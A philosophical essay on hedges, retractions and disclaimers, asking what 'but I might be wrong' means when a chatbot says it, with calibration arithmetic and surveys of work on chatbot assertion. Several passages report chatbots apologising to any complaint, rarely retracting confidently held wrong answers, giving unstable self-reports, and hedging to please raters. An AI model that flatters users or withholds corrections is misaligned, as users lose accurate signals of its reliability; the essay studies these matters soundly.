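A person can know that Jane left, believe it, suspect it or merely guess it. Benton and van Elswyk propose that the stronger the epistemic position a speaker presents herself as having, the more responsible she is for what she says. They call this the responsibility–position link.

Suppose a colleague says, "The museum shuts at five," and it shuts at four. You have a complaint, because she presented herself as knowing and she didn't know. If she had said, "I think the museum shuts at five," she would have been responsible only for believing it, on whatever grounds a belief requires. That standard is easier to meet, though she could still fail it, for instance if she had just read a sign that said four.

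The link fits the knowledge norm well. Williamson holds that an asserter takes on responsibility for the truth of what she asserts, and meets that responsibility by knowing it is true. A speaker who hedges claims less authority and so takes on less responsibility. The link also holds without any norm. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that asserting something involves representing oneself as believing it, and on his view a hedge represents the speaker as less confident than a flat claim would.

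Benton and van Elswyk doubt that philosophers who define assertion as a commitment to defend a claim against challenges can appeal to the link. For these philosophers, seeming to believe a claim is only a normal side effect of asserting it. A hedge should then change the side effect but not the commitment, and that isn't what happens. This argument may be too quick, because a commitment theorist could say that "I think" changes what the speaker undertakes to defend, from knowing the claim to having some reason for it.

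"I think" could weaken a claim in two ways, which usually occur together. It hints that the speaker doesn't know, since she could have said "I know" and didn't, and it commits her to less. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle separate the two with the sentence "The talk was about population ethics, or so I think, at least." The words "at least" cancel the hint by leaving open that she knows, but the sentence is still a hedge. So a speaker can weaken a claim without implying that she doesn't know it.

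A speaker can even weaken a claim without mentioning her own state of mind. In van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse*, someone asks which houseplant wilted and gets the answer "Theresa said that the monstera wilted." This answer is weaker than "The monstera wilted", although it describes only what Theresa said. On van Elswyk's view, a speaker signals by default that she knows what she claims, and a hedge replaces that signal. Here, the new signal is that Theresa vouches for the claim. By the same reasoning, "According to the guidebook, the bridge opened in 1932" is a hedge, unless the speaker adds that the guidebook is right.

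A simple check is to challenge the claim. "How do you know?" is a natural response to "The monstera wilted" but a strange one to "The monstera wilted, I think."

### Whether a hedged claim is still an assertion

Suppose a speaker says, "Jane, I guess, left the party." If this is an assertion that Jane left, the knowledge norm requires her to know it, but she has said that she is guessing. Yet she has done nothing wrong. Benton and van Elswyk therefore advise defenders of the norm to treat hedged claims as other acts, such as guesses and conjectures, which also present something as true but aren't governed by the knowledge norm.

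A defender could instead say that the speaker is asserting and breaking a rule, but that listeners let it pass because she is open about it. Sanford Goldberg, who thinks the standard for assertion varies with context, suggested to Benton and van Elswyk that a hedged claim below the local standard is perhaps an assertion "by courtesy", which listeners accept because the speaker is trying to be helpful. Benton and van Elswyk answer that announcing a breach doesn't excuse it. A driver who says "I'm blocking your gate" while parking across it is being honest but is still blocking the gate. Since hedged claims seem blameless, the hedge must change which rule applies.

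Another option is to loosen the norm until it covers both hedged and unhedged claims. Rachel McKinnon's version requires only that the speaker have supportive reasons suited to the context, so both "Jane left" and "Jane left, I think" can count as proper assertions. But then it is hard to see what a speaker protects herself against by adding "I think". McKinnon's norm also implies that some Moorean sentences are acceptable.

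Benton and van Elswyk's preferred classification also has a drawback. It might need a separate speech act for each of "I suspect", "I think" and "I'm fairly sure", because each presents the speaker as being in a different position. They also admit that some linguistic evidence favours counting claims that end with "I think" as assertions, and they leave the question open. Whichever label is right, the speaker still puts the claim forward and is responsible for something.

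### What a listener can do with a hedged claim

In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that hedges survive because they warn listeners how weak the speaker's position is. The linguist Elin McCready proposed instead that hedging exempts a claim from affecting the speaker's reputation. Van Elswyk objects that listeners gain nothing from this exemption and would soon learn to ignore hedged claims, so hedges would probably have died out if they only protected speakers. A person who has a fair idea when a bridge opened, but doesn't know, can say "I think it was 1932." Without hedges, she would have to keep quiet or give a false impression of knowing.

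Under his proposed positional norm, a speaker may use a sentence only if she is in the position it signals. She may say "The bridge opened in 1932" only if she knows it did, "I think the bridge opened in 1932" only if she thinks it did, and "The bridge probably opened in 1932" only if that is probable on her evidence. For unhedged sentences, this rule has the same effect as the knowledge norm, but it also covers all weaker claims.

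A hedge also limits what a listener may conclude. Suppose an archivist tells a museum employee who is writing a caption that the bridge possibly opened in 1932. On the archivist's word alone, the employee may treat 1932 as a possibility but not as a fact. If she prints the date without the hedge and a visitor asks how she knows, she can't refer the visitor to the archivist, who vouched only for the possibility.

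The positional norm forbids a speaker to signal a stronger position than she has, but allows her to signal a weaker one. An archivist who knows the date also thinks it, so she may say "I think". She might do this to avoid blame or to keep the peace with a touchy colleague, and it is very hard to catch. Van Elswyk calls this strategic hedging. The listener gets a tentative date when she could have had a firm one. Van Elswyk adds that the archivist may be misleading the listener, since people who hear "I think" tend to infer that the speaker has nothing stronger to offer. But a speaker could hedge every sentence without breaking the positional norm, even if this made her little use to anyone.

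Some caveats are disclaimers attached to a single claim. The speaker uses them to tell the listener what she can expect if things go wrong, not how likely that is. Van Elswyk doesn't count "Don't hold me to this, but the corgi splooted" (lay flat with its back legs stretched out) as a hedge, because the speaker still signals that she knows. The caveat concerns only whether the listener may blame her later. Similarly, a solicitor at a party may say, "This isn't legal advice, but the deadline is Friday," while knowing that it is Friday.

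### What retraction undoes

Retracting a claim is supposed to remove all of the speaker's responsibility for it, whereas weakening it leaves some in place. Much of the recent interest in retraction comes from the philosopher John MacFarlane, who describes it as taking back an earlier speech act and proposes a rule about when people must do it. *How to Dispel the Asymmetry Concerning Retraction* illustrates the rule with a boy called Joey, who likes fish sticks and says that they are tasty. Ten years later he can't stand them. On MacFarlane's view, what Joey said is false by his current tastes, so he has to take it back, even though he was right to say it at the time. Kneer and Marsili review the experiments in *The truth about assertion and retraction* and conclude that ordinary speakers recognise no such requirement.

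There is less controversy about what a retraction does than about when someone owes one. In *Actually, Scratch That!*, Caponetto defines retraction as an act that ends the normative effects of an earlier one. Suppose Jill tells Jack that Mel broke his trophy, and then takes it back. Jack can no longer demand her evidence or repeat the story on her authority. But the retraction is not retroactive, so it remains true that she said it and was answerable for it until she took it back. It also doesn't remove the causal effects, and Jack may stay angry with Mel.

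Caponetto also lists conditions that a retraction must meet. A speaker can retract only something she has already said, though she may do so in the same breath, as in "I'll be there… Actually, scratch that! I can't." She must retract it herself, and the relevant audience must realise that she is doing so. Sometimes the audience must also agree. Bussière-Caraes et al. give the example of Shannon, who bets Raymond sixpence that it will rain, glances at the forecast and tries to take the bet back, but Raymond tells her it's too late.

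To retract a claim is to withdraw it without asserting that it is false. Kukla, who developed an account of retraction with Dan Steinberg, points out in *The Ethics of Retraction* that people can take back things they still believe and could still justify, perhaps because they don't want their name attached to them. So someone who hears "The bridge opened in 1932. No, scratch that" can no longer take the speaker's word for the date, but hasn't learned that it is wrong.

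For Kukla, a successful retraction removes the main effect of the original act but can leave others behind. If a speaker withdraws a warning, for example, the listener has still heard it. Kukla also requires the speaker to stop acting as though she were entitled to the claim. Suppose a guide says, "The bridge opened in 1932. No, scratch that," and a minute later remarks that the bridge was seven years old when the Second World War began. For Kukla, her retraction has failed. Caponetto would say that it took effect but was defective, because the guide's later behaviour is inconsistent with it. They agree that a speaker who has really taken back *p* shouldn't go on relying on *p*.

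### The same caveat before and after a claim

Nobody can retract a claim they haven't made yet, so the position of a caveat affects how it reads. "The bridge opened in 1932. But I might be wrong" can sound like someone having second thoughts, because the caveat follows the claim. In "I might be wrong, but the bridge opened in 1932", the caveat comes too early to be a retraction, and the obvious alternative is that it tells the listener how firmly to take the date. The word "but" adds to this difference, since it tends to give more weight to what follows it. A speaker who says "The flat is small, but it's cheap" is recommending the flat, while one who says "The flat is cheap, but it's small" isn't.

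Caponetto and Marsili argue in *Counterevidentials* that a caveat that follows a claim usually weakens it rather than cancelling it. Their main example is Jill's remark "Mel broke your trophy—but I was drunk last night." It is a little odd, but much less so than a Moorean sentence, and people do say such things. In a film they quote, a witness says that it was definitely a man, then admits that it was dark. The listener can make sense of Jill's remark by supposing that she spoke too firmly and is now correcting herself. Caponetto and Marsili call this an amendment, which changes the strength of a speech act without retracting it.

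Their best evidence comes from judgments about lying. Suppose Jill broke the trophy herself. If she says that Mel did it and adds that she was drunk, most people think she has lied. If she instead adds "Just kidding!" or "Actually, let me take that back", they generally don't. A full retraction seems to cancel the lie, but the remark about being drunk doesn't, so she must still be answerable for something. If people were simply neglecting the second half of the sentence, they should condemn her when she adds "Just kidding!" as well.

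Not every speech act can be weakened by a caveat. In another of Caponetto and Marsili's examples, someone promises to get up at seven and then admits to being hopeless in the mornings. This leaves at most a statement of what the speaker intends, not a weaker promise. Claims can be weakened because a speaker can be more or less committed to them.

The rule that an early caveat is a hedge also has exceptions. Caponetto and Marsili reverse Jill's remark: she first mentions the drink and the crowd, then says, "But Mel broke your trophy." Now the claim sounds stronger, as if she saw it so clearly that being drunk made no difference. A phrase like "I think" applies to the claim it introduces, but Jill mentions her drinking as a separate fact and then overrides it.

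"I might be wrong" falls somewhere between these cases, and linguists disagree about it. McCready treats "I might be wrong about this, but the monstera wilted" as a hedge. Taken literally, it would mean the speaker believes both that the plant wilted and that it may not have, so a charitable listener concludes that the speaker is making a weaker claim. Van Elswyk considers the sentence odd and has found no informants who accept it. He thinks "I might be wrong about this, but I think the monstera wilted" is fine, which suggests that "I think" is the hedge.

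That judgement seems too strict for everyday English, where people often say "I might be wrong, but". Perhaps they mostly use it to introduce opinions, as in "I might be wrong, but she looked upset", and listeners supply the "I think". Listeners have less reason to do so when the claim is about a plant or a date. Word order doesn't settle how to take a caveat. A listener has to see whether the speaker still relies on the date afterwards to know whether "But I might be wrong" took it back.

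### Blanket disclaimers and the preface paradox

An author who warns that her book contains mistakes isn't taking back any particular sentence in it. The logician David Makinson described the puzzle this creates, the preface paradox, in 1965. Suppose a historian's book makes 100 claims, and she has checked and believes every one. She also knows that books like hers always contain errors, so she writes in the preface that at least one of her claims is false. Her claims and her preface can't all be true, yet she seems entirely reasonable.

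The arithmetic supports her. If each claim is 98% likely to be true and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 87%. She can be very confident of each claim and still be fairly confident that the book contains a mistake. (Independence matters here. If she copied all 100 dates from one almanac, and the almanac is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance of an error is only 2%.)

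When a book makes many claims, a warning of this kind has very little effect on any one of them. Suppose a reader learns for certain that at least one claim in the book is false. The table shows how much this should lower her confidence in a randomly chosen claim, again assuming that each claim is 98% likely to be true and that errors are independent.

| Claims in the book | Chance of at least one error | Chance that a given claim is true, once the reader learns there is an error |
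|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 49% |
| 10 | 18% | 89% |
| 100 | 87% | 97.7% |

If a book makes 100 claims, accepting the preface's warning that it contains an error lowers the author's confidence in any one of them from 98% to 97.7%. But the same warning contradicts a book that makes only one claim. An author who published the single sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" and warned that the book contained an error would be saying something very close to Moore's "I believe that he has gone out, but he has not".

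The preface poses a problem for the knowledge norm. If the historian obeyed the norm throughout, she would know all 100 claims and also know that one of them is false. Nobody can know something false, so she must break the norm at least once, and she can work this out before she publishes. Softening the preface to "some errors may remain" removes the contradiction but leaves part of the problem. If she knew every claim and put them together, it seems she would know the book has no errors, and then she shouldn't say that some may remain.

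One reply is that an assertion can be improper but excusable. The historian reasonably thinks, of each claim, that she knows it. When she gets a date wrong, she breaks the norm but has an excuse, like the tourist with the misprinted guidebook. This is compatible with Benton and van Elswyk's point that announcing a breach doesn't excuse it, because her excuse comes from having checked the dates, not from the preface.

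A defender can also deny that knowledge adds up in this way. Each claim carries a small risk of error, and the risks accumulate over 100 claims, so a person might know each claim without knowing that all of them are true. This denial doesn't undermine Williamson's argument about Moorean sentences, which only goes from knowing a conjunction to knowing each half. If the historian happens to have made no mistakes, she can know each claim in the book and still be right to say that errors may remain, but she would break the norm if she said flatly that there is an error.

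Both replies assume that the historian has evidence for each claim beyond a 98% success rate, such as a photograph or an official record. Otherwise she would be like the lottery ticket holder who believes his ticket will lose. He is very likely to be right but, on the usual view, doesn't know it. Asserting any date in the book would then violate the knowledge norm, and the preface wouldn't change that.

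The preface is easier to reconcile with norms that require only reasonable belief. These norms permit all 100 claims at 98%, and arguably the preface at 87%. Mandelkern and Dorst can say that the historian acts certain while making each claim and stops doing so in the preface. But anyone who defends a norm that permits "*p*, but I don't know that *p*" needs another explanation for why it sounds absurd, so the preface doesn't settle the matter in favor of these views.

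"This chatbot can make mistakes" is weaker than the historian's preface because it doesn't state that any mistake has occurred. A reader who already expected errors in 2% of answers learns nothing from it. A reader who thought the chatbot was never wrong should become less confident in every answer by the same amount.

### Telling the readings apart

The three readings of "but I might be wrong" make different predictions about the speaker.

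| | Retraction | Weakened claim | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker go on relying on *p*? | No | Yes, cautiously | Yes, as if she had added nothing |
| Does the caveat vary with her confidence? | Usually | Yes | No |
| Should a hearer doubt this claim more than the speaker's others? | Yes, since she no longer has the speaker's word for it | Yes, somewhat | No |

A follow-up question can test whether a chatbot still relies on a claim after hedging it. Suppose a chatbot answers that a bridge opened in 1932 but adds that this might be wrong, and the user then asks how old the bridge was in 1950. The answer "18" relies on the date, so the caveat wasn't a retraction, or at least wasn't a consistent one. "18, if the date is right" fits a weakened claim. A chatbot that had retracted the date would have to reply that it has no opening date to work from. The test is good at detecting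 retractions but poor at separating weakened claims from disclaimers, because speakers often build on a tentative claim without repeating the hedge.

A better way to tell a weakened claim from a disclaimer is to check whether the caveat varies with the speaker's confidence, though this requires many answers. Someone who adds "I might be wrong" to everything is repeating a general disclaimer, whatever the phrase normally means. The test is less useful for identifying retractions. People mostly take back claims they have come to doubt, but Kukla notes that they can also take back claims they still believe.

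A caveat helps the hearer only if the claims that carry it are wrong more often than the rest. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% of them right, and it hedges 20% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Then about 47% of its hedged answers are wrong, compared with about 9% of its unhedged answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 160 | 140 | 300 | 53% |
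| Unhedged | 640 | 60 | 700 | 91% |
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 80% |

A user should lower her confidence in an answer from 80% to 53% if it is hedged, and raise it to 91% if it is not. If she has time to check only 300 answers, she should check the hedged ones, which contain 140 of the 200 mistakes.

Now suppose that the model hedges 30% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It still produces 300 hedged answers, but 240 of them (80%) are right, the same proportion as among the unhedged answers. Checking all the hedged answers would turn up only 60 mistakes, no more than she could expect from checking 300 answers at random. She therefore learns nothing about *p* from the hedge, although its wording hasn't changed.

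The same hedging habits can also mean different things in different models. If a model is right 98% of the time and still hedges 20% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, its hedged answers are right 93% of the time, which is better than the unhedged answers of the model in the table. So "I might be wrong" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, and a user needs some idea of the model's overall accuracy to interpret it.

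These figures measure how well hedges match mistakes rather than the model's confidence. A model that is confident in most of its wrong answers could hedge exactly where it is unsure and still leave most of those wrong answers unhedged. Its hedges would accurately reflect its confidence, but the user would be no better off.

The mixture of questions can also make hedging look more informative than it is. Suppose 500 of the questions are about geography and the model gets them all right, while the other 500 are about drug doses and it gets 300 right. It adds "I might be wrong" to every answer about doses and to no others. Its hedged answers are then right 60% of the time and its unhedged ones 100%. The caveat does give users a reason to trust the model less about doses than about geography, but it wouldn't help a nurse decide which of two answers about doses to check first, because both would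 have it.

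## What a hedge is if a chatbot cannot fully assert

Retracting, weakening and disclaiming all presuppose a speaker who can make a claim and answer for it. If a chatbot can't do that, there may be no claim for "but I might be wrong" to retract or weaken.

A hedge would still have a meaning even if a chatbot cannot fully assert it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" keeps its ordinary meaning, and can be true, when a chatbot produces it without intending anything. They compare this to a doctor accidentally sending a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child that says "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The doctor didn't intend to tell the nurse anything, but a nurse who runs a test at four can fairly claim to have followed instructions. If they are right, "I might be wrong" is true when it comes from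 any chatbot that makes mistakes. This doesn't settle what a chatbot does by producing the sentence, and each of the main views about chatbot assertion gives a different answer.

### What each view makes of a hedge

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function, which is roughly the purpose of being true or informative, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model fine-tuned for correctness may meet it but fails the second. According to Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, sanctioning involves people keeping track of the asserter's credibility, the asserter being sensitive to this, and a loss of credibility being bad for it. Users do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive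 to their judgments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests a bad reputation could harm. They compare this to an imaginary thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings, which responds to criticism but doesn't seem to assert anything.

If Butlin and Viebahn are right, a chatbot has no responsibility that a hedge could reduce. The hedge could still indicate how reliable an answer is, as "±2°C" does on a thermometer's display. Whether it does depends on the training. If training rewards hedges on wrong answers and penalises them on right ones, the hedge acquires a descriptive function of its own. If raters just like a modest tone, the function of "I might be wrong" is to please them, even if the dates the model gives have the function of being correct. Raters who penalise unhedged mistakes more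 heavily than hedged ones will also teach a model to hedge as a cautious person does, although this protects only the company's reputation.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that chatbots assert, but his argument starts from what conversational partners owe each other. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for her listener, meaning she is disposed to take the listener's goal in the conversation properly into account and act accordingly. A speaker who has this respect is owed it in return. Almotahari argues that people don't owe it to today's language models, so the models can't have it and aren't cooperative speakers. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do, so the models can't assert either.

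People often hedge out of consideration for the listener. An archivist might say "I think it was 1932" because she realises that her colleague is about to print the date. On Almotahari's view, a chatbot can't hedge in this way. A hedge falls short of a full assertion, but his argument rules out cooperative speech of every kind. He suggests that models may instead be like reliable clocks, from which people can tell the time without anyone telling it to them. A hedge would then resemble a clock's low-battery light, which gives people a reason to doubt the time but isn't advice. The most doubtful step in the argument is the inference from what people owe chatbots to what chatbots are like. Almotahari defines respect as a disposition, and a model that adapts its answers to the user's purpose at least behaves as if it had one. Someone impressed by this behaviour could reverse the argument and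 conclude that people do owe the model something.

Perhaps someone other than the chatbot makes the claim. On the proxy view, which the philosopher Philip Nickel first proposed, the people or company behind a machine are responsible for its statements, if anyone is. Williams and Bayne retell his example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. This view fits the footer under a chatbot's answers, which the company wrote, but not a hedge inside an answer. "I think the bridge opened in 1932" would have to mean that the company thinks so, and probably nobody there has considered the matter. Older systems avoid this difficulty, such as the programs Stone and Stojnić mention that turn weather simulations into written forecasts. If one of those produces "rain is likely", the hedge belongs to the designers who decided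 which figures count as likely, whereas no designer made such a decision about a chatbot's "I think".

The footer also causes trouble for the proxy view. One of its clearest cases is a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines, and Williams and Bayne object that this works only because the department endorses whatever the system produces. A company that prints "This chatbot can make mistakes" under every answer seems to be withholding that endorsement. Perhaps it stands behind the answers in general and admits that some are wrong, like the historian in her preface. But if it is refusing to vouch for any of them, it isn't speaking through the chatbot at all. (Whether a court would accept the refusal is a separate question.)

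Some proxies, such as spokespeople, have more freedom. Butlin and Viebahn point out that such a proxy makes her own assertions about what her principal believes. Her hedges then concern the principal's position. That reading makes sense for an airline's chatbot that says "I think refunds take ten days", which would be expressing doubt about the airline's policy. It does not fit a general chatbot's hedge about the bridge, because the company behind the chatbot has no position on the bridge.

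Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that users are playing a game of make-believe. On his view, a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, but users can learn real facts from them by treating them as the words of a character. Similarly, someone told that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot can find the real town by pretending that Italy is a boot. If so, a hedge makes the character's claim tentative within the game, but it doesn't weaken any literal claim, because the chatbot hasn't made one.

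Whether that fictional hedge is useful outside the game depends on a distinction that *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) draws between assertions and apologies. Pretending that a chatbot asserts a date helps the user learn about the bridge, whereas pretending that it apologises tells her only about the imaginary feelings of an imaginary person. "I might be wrong" is about the speaker, like an apology, but it is also evidence about the date if the chatbot adds it to wrong dates more often than to right ones. Otherwise the user learns only that the character is modest. Stone and Stojnić reject Mallory's premise that the outputs are meaningless, but a fictionalist could give up that premise and still say that the *asserting* is make-believe.

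Williams and Bayne call chatbots proto-asserters, meaning that they have only some of an asserter's features, or have them only partly. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" It is hard to say whether she has asserted anything. Chatbots explain and defend their answers, and withdraw them when corrected, but their ability to reason about other minds is brittle and people can't fully sanction them. They may also have belief-like states. Williams and Bayne cite an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who got two models to treat false statements as true, and vice versa, by shifting their internal activity in a particular direction.

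On this view, a chatbot's commitment to a claim can be low for two unrelated reasons. One is uncertainty, which a hedge conveys. The other is that the chatbot is only partly the kind of thing that can commit itself, which applies equally to claims it gets right every time. "Zoo!" is less than a full assertion but isn't tentative, while "maybe zoo" would be less than a full assertion and tentative as well. Hedging may be harder than asserting, because it requires some sensitivity to one's own reliability as well as to the facts. A chatbot could therefore be quite close to asserting and much further from hedging. The proto-assertion view doesn't predict how much further, and Williams and Bayne accept that even their claim about current chatbots could turn out false as the evidence develops.

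### Two meanings of "loose talk"

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, for example that it understands a question about the capital of France. They don't treat its mistakes as evidence that it lacks a mind, because people also make things up and cling to beliefs against the evidence. If they are right, a chatbot's hedge works the same way as a person's. "I think the bridge opened in 1932" is true if the chatbot thinks it did, and a chatbot that hedges everything is being evasive or overcautious.

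A sceptic could answer that people who say "ChatGPT thinks it was 1932" are speaking loosely, like someone who says "It's three o'clock" at two minutes past. Cappelen and Dever reply that talk about chatbots doesn't behave like loose talk. A person who gives the time loosely will usually back down when pressed ("All right, 3:02"), and adding a word like "exactly" rules out the loose reading. Two minutes is also a measurable distance from the truth, but there is no obvious scale on which "thinks" is slightly off. Nor do people have a precise way of talking about chatbots for which the loose one is shorthand. This last point isn't decisive, because Stone and Stojnić do compose a literal replacement for ChatGPT's assurance that it will judge a writer's essays by reading them. But their replacement mentions statistical patterns and measures of reader engagement, and it is hard to imagine anyone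 talking that way.

Even a chatbot that knows things might not hedge the way a person does. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, allows that chatbots may count as knowing things but argues that they don't base what they say on this knowledge, and that further training won't change this. If so, a chatbot could know the date and still produce "I think" for an unrelated reason. Marks and Tegmark's experiment counts against the strongest version of this claim, since changing the models' belief-like states changed their outputs. But the experiment concerned how the models treated true and false statements, so it remains unclear whether their hedges respond to the same states.

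Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, uses "loose talk" for what chatbots themselves produce, not for what people say about them. He argues that only a person can assert, because an assertion is a commitment, and breaking a commitment must have consequences for whoever made it. A person has reasons to care about herself, so other people can sanction her. If a visitor challenges a date, someone who got it from an archivist can pass the challenge on to the archivist, but someone who got it from a chatbot has to answer for it alone.

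Schlangen argues that if a chatbot gave a source for every claim, the attributions would be as unreliable as the claims, and the same may be true of hedges. He also rejects the warning "ChatGPT can make errors" and would rather tell people to trust a chatbot as much as a conversation in a dream. The usual warning implies a speaker who normally vouches for what it says and occasionally slips, and hedging a few answers may also imply that somebody vouches for the rest. His argument shows that the user has nobody to hold responsible, but a hedge could still be more reliable than the claim it accompanies, because a system that is often wrong about dates could be good at flagging the doubtful ones.

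Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes that machine outputs should be judged by warrants that people can challenge, not by confidence alone. By that standard, a chatbot that hedges a date well would still need to show where the date came from.

### The chatbot that says it has no beliefs

Suppose a chatbot says, "I'm an AI, so I don't have beliefs," and then tells the user that the bridge opened in 1932. Because the denial covers every claim the chatbot makes, it has in effect produced "The bridge opened in 1932, but I don't believe that it did." That is the belief version of Moore's paradox, and the chatbot repeats it with every fact it states. This follows from the definitions alone. The historian's preface is milder because she still believes each claim.

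The denial "I have no beliefs" is a problem even by itself. The belief norm requires a speaker to believe what she asserts, but believing this denial would make it false. The knowledge norm requires her to know what she asserts, which is impossible here because knowing the denial would involve believing it. The denial may be true of a chatbot, but no speaker can assert it truly while obeying either norm.

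One way to resolve this is to say that the denial is false. Cappelen and Dever would agree, and Williams and Bayne might call it partly false. But this casts doubt on everything else the chatbot says about itself. If training has taught it to deny beliefs that it has, it may be equally uninformed when it says "I'm not sure." Questioning it further won't settle the matter. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that conversation alone can't distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation. That study planted known concepts in models' internal activity and found that the models could sometimes notice and name them, so their self-reports aren't worthless, but they can be very unstable. *claude and performative uncertainty*, a forum post, quotes two older Claude models that denied being conscious when asked directly but claimed to be conscious after a different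 lead-in. Consciousness isn't the same as belief, but the example shows that a trained denial may be weak evidence.

One could also say that the chatbot isn't asserting the date, just as Robin, the pupil with the worksheet, wasn't asserting the line she read out. But Robin's comment on the line was her own, whereas a chatbot produces the date and the denial in the same way. If the date isn't an assertion, neither is the denial, and the user can't take the chatbot's word that it has no beliefs. On the proxy view, the company can assert the date through the chatbot while the denial concerns only the machine, just as Wittgenstein's railway announcer can announce a train that he personally doubts is coming. This requires a company that is willing to take responsibility for the date. Ordinary readers don't seem to make such allowances, since in experiments they judge ChatGPT's Moorean sentences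 much as they judge a person's.

The remaining option is to define "belief" more narrowly, perhaps as something conscious. The chatbot could then lack beliefs in that sense and still have whatever state a claim requires. This has some precedent in humans. Fileva and Brakel (2018), in *Just another article on Moore's paradox, but we don't believe that*, argue that people can rationally assert some Moorean sentences, because the conditions for ascribing a belief to oneself differ from those for making a claim about the world. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a woman on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results and has crossed safely many times, but who still steps back as if the glass will give way. Her evidence supports "The skywalk is safe", while her reaction supports "but I do not believe it is". Similarly, a chatbot's training data might support the date it states, while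 facts about how it works might support its denial that it believes it.

The parallel is imperfect, since the woman is torn about the skywalk and the chatbot need not be torn about the bridge. The narrower sense also makes the denial uninformative, because "I have no beliefs" no longer tells the user whether the chatbot has a settled answer. It also fits poorly with "I think it was 1932", where "think" must have the broader sense. Still, this seems the least problematic solution if the chatbot states the restriction, for example by saying that it doesn't have beliefs in the way people do. Otherwise, the user has to guess which sense it is using.

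### Whether a chatbot can take anything back

Chatbots often produce what look like retractions, but if a chatbot never had to answer for a statement, it has no commitment to cancel by saying "scrap that". Magnus and colleagues describe a Llama model that wouldn't link to its sources and said that links might violate copyright. When the user objected, the model replied that it had no insight into the reasons for the policy and shouldn't have made any claims about copyright, then apologised.

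Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can't genuinely apologise, even if they can assert. Apologising is an act that requires attitudes about oneself, which a chatbot doesn't acquire by echoing other people's first-person sentences. A serious apology also accepts responsibility and commits the speaker to doing better. They think a chatbot can at most offer a rote apology, like a bank's recorded message to callers on hold.

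Retraction is also directed at something the speaker did earlier, but it demands much less, since people can retract claims without remorse. The speaker must have made the claim and must stop relying on it. A chatbot can stop relying on a date even if it never claimed it, and the user can check this by asking how old the bridge was in 1950. For someone writing a caption, this may be the most important part of a retraction.

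The proxy view adds a condition for retraction. Speakers can retract only their own claims, so if the date was the company's claim, the chatbot's "scrap that" counts as a retraction only if the company has authorised it to withdraw claims as well as make them. For Williams and Bayne, by contrast, a chatbot resembles an asserter partly by withdrawing unsupported claims, so on their view one that does this consistently is closer to having made a claim.

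A chatbot's withdrawal may also not last. Magnus and colleagues point out that many chatbots keep no record of a conversation once the user closes it. Such a chatbot can repeat the withdrawn date to the next person who asks, or to the same person an hour later. By Kukla's standard, a human guide who repeated the date like this wouldn't have retracted it.

What a user can learn from a chatbot's retraction depends on what prompted it. Magnus and colleagues find that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. They opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by saying that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130, without mentioning the topic, and it said it was really sorry. If chatbots retracted claims this easily, a retraction would be no evidence of whether the original claim was true.

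*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models can retract their own wrong answers but rarely do, and that they fail to when they internally believe the answer is correct. Changing that belief changed whether they retracted, so a retraction can carry information about the model's state even if the model never had the standing to make the claim. But models are therefore least likely to withdraw the errors they are most confident about, and users are least likely to be warned of those errors in any other way.

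## Experiments on how people take Moorean sentences and hedged answers

A reader who finds "but I might be wrong" in a chatbot's answer has to decide what to do about it, whether or not the chatbot can assert anything. Philosophers have mostly relied on their own intuitions to work out how readers respond, and they sometimes disagree, as they do over "I might be wrong about this, but the monstera wilted". Experimenters have since tested Moorean sentences on hundreds of people. Others have measured whether people still act on a hedged answer, which matters more to chatbot users.

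### Moorean sentences from a person and from ChatGPT

Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández (2026), in *Moore perspective-taking*, ran six experiments with 600 participants and compared three kinds of sentence:

- contradictions, such as "It is raining, but it isn't";
- Moorean sentences, such as "It is raining, but I don't think that";
- ordinary sentences, such as "It is raining, but it's okay".

Participants found the Moorean sentences more acceptable than the contradictions and less acceptable than the ordinary sentences. The order was the same whether a person or ChatGPT produced the sentences.

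That middle position is roughly what philosophers would expect of a sentence that is absurd but could be true. It is a slight problem for the simplest version of van Elswyk's proposal, in which a silent "I know" turns the Moorean sentence into a contradiction. The sentence should then sound as bad as "It is raining, but it isn't", and it doesn't. This hardly refutes the proposal, since people may be slower to notice a contradiction when one half of it is silent.

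Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández explain the oddity by mindreading, or working out what other people think. A listener who hears "It is raining" concludes that the speaker thinks it is raining, and "but I don't think that" clashes with this. Van Elswyk had already developed this idea in *Assertoric mindreading* (2025). The summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, calls the mindreading "spontaneous", which bears on Williams's objection to Moore that the sentence sounds absurd even from a known liar. If listeners attribute the belief automatically, they may do it even when they know better, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them.

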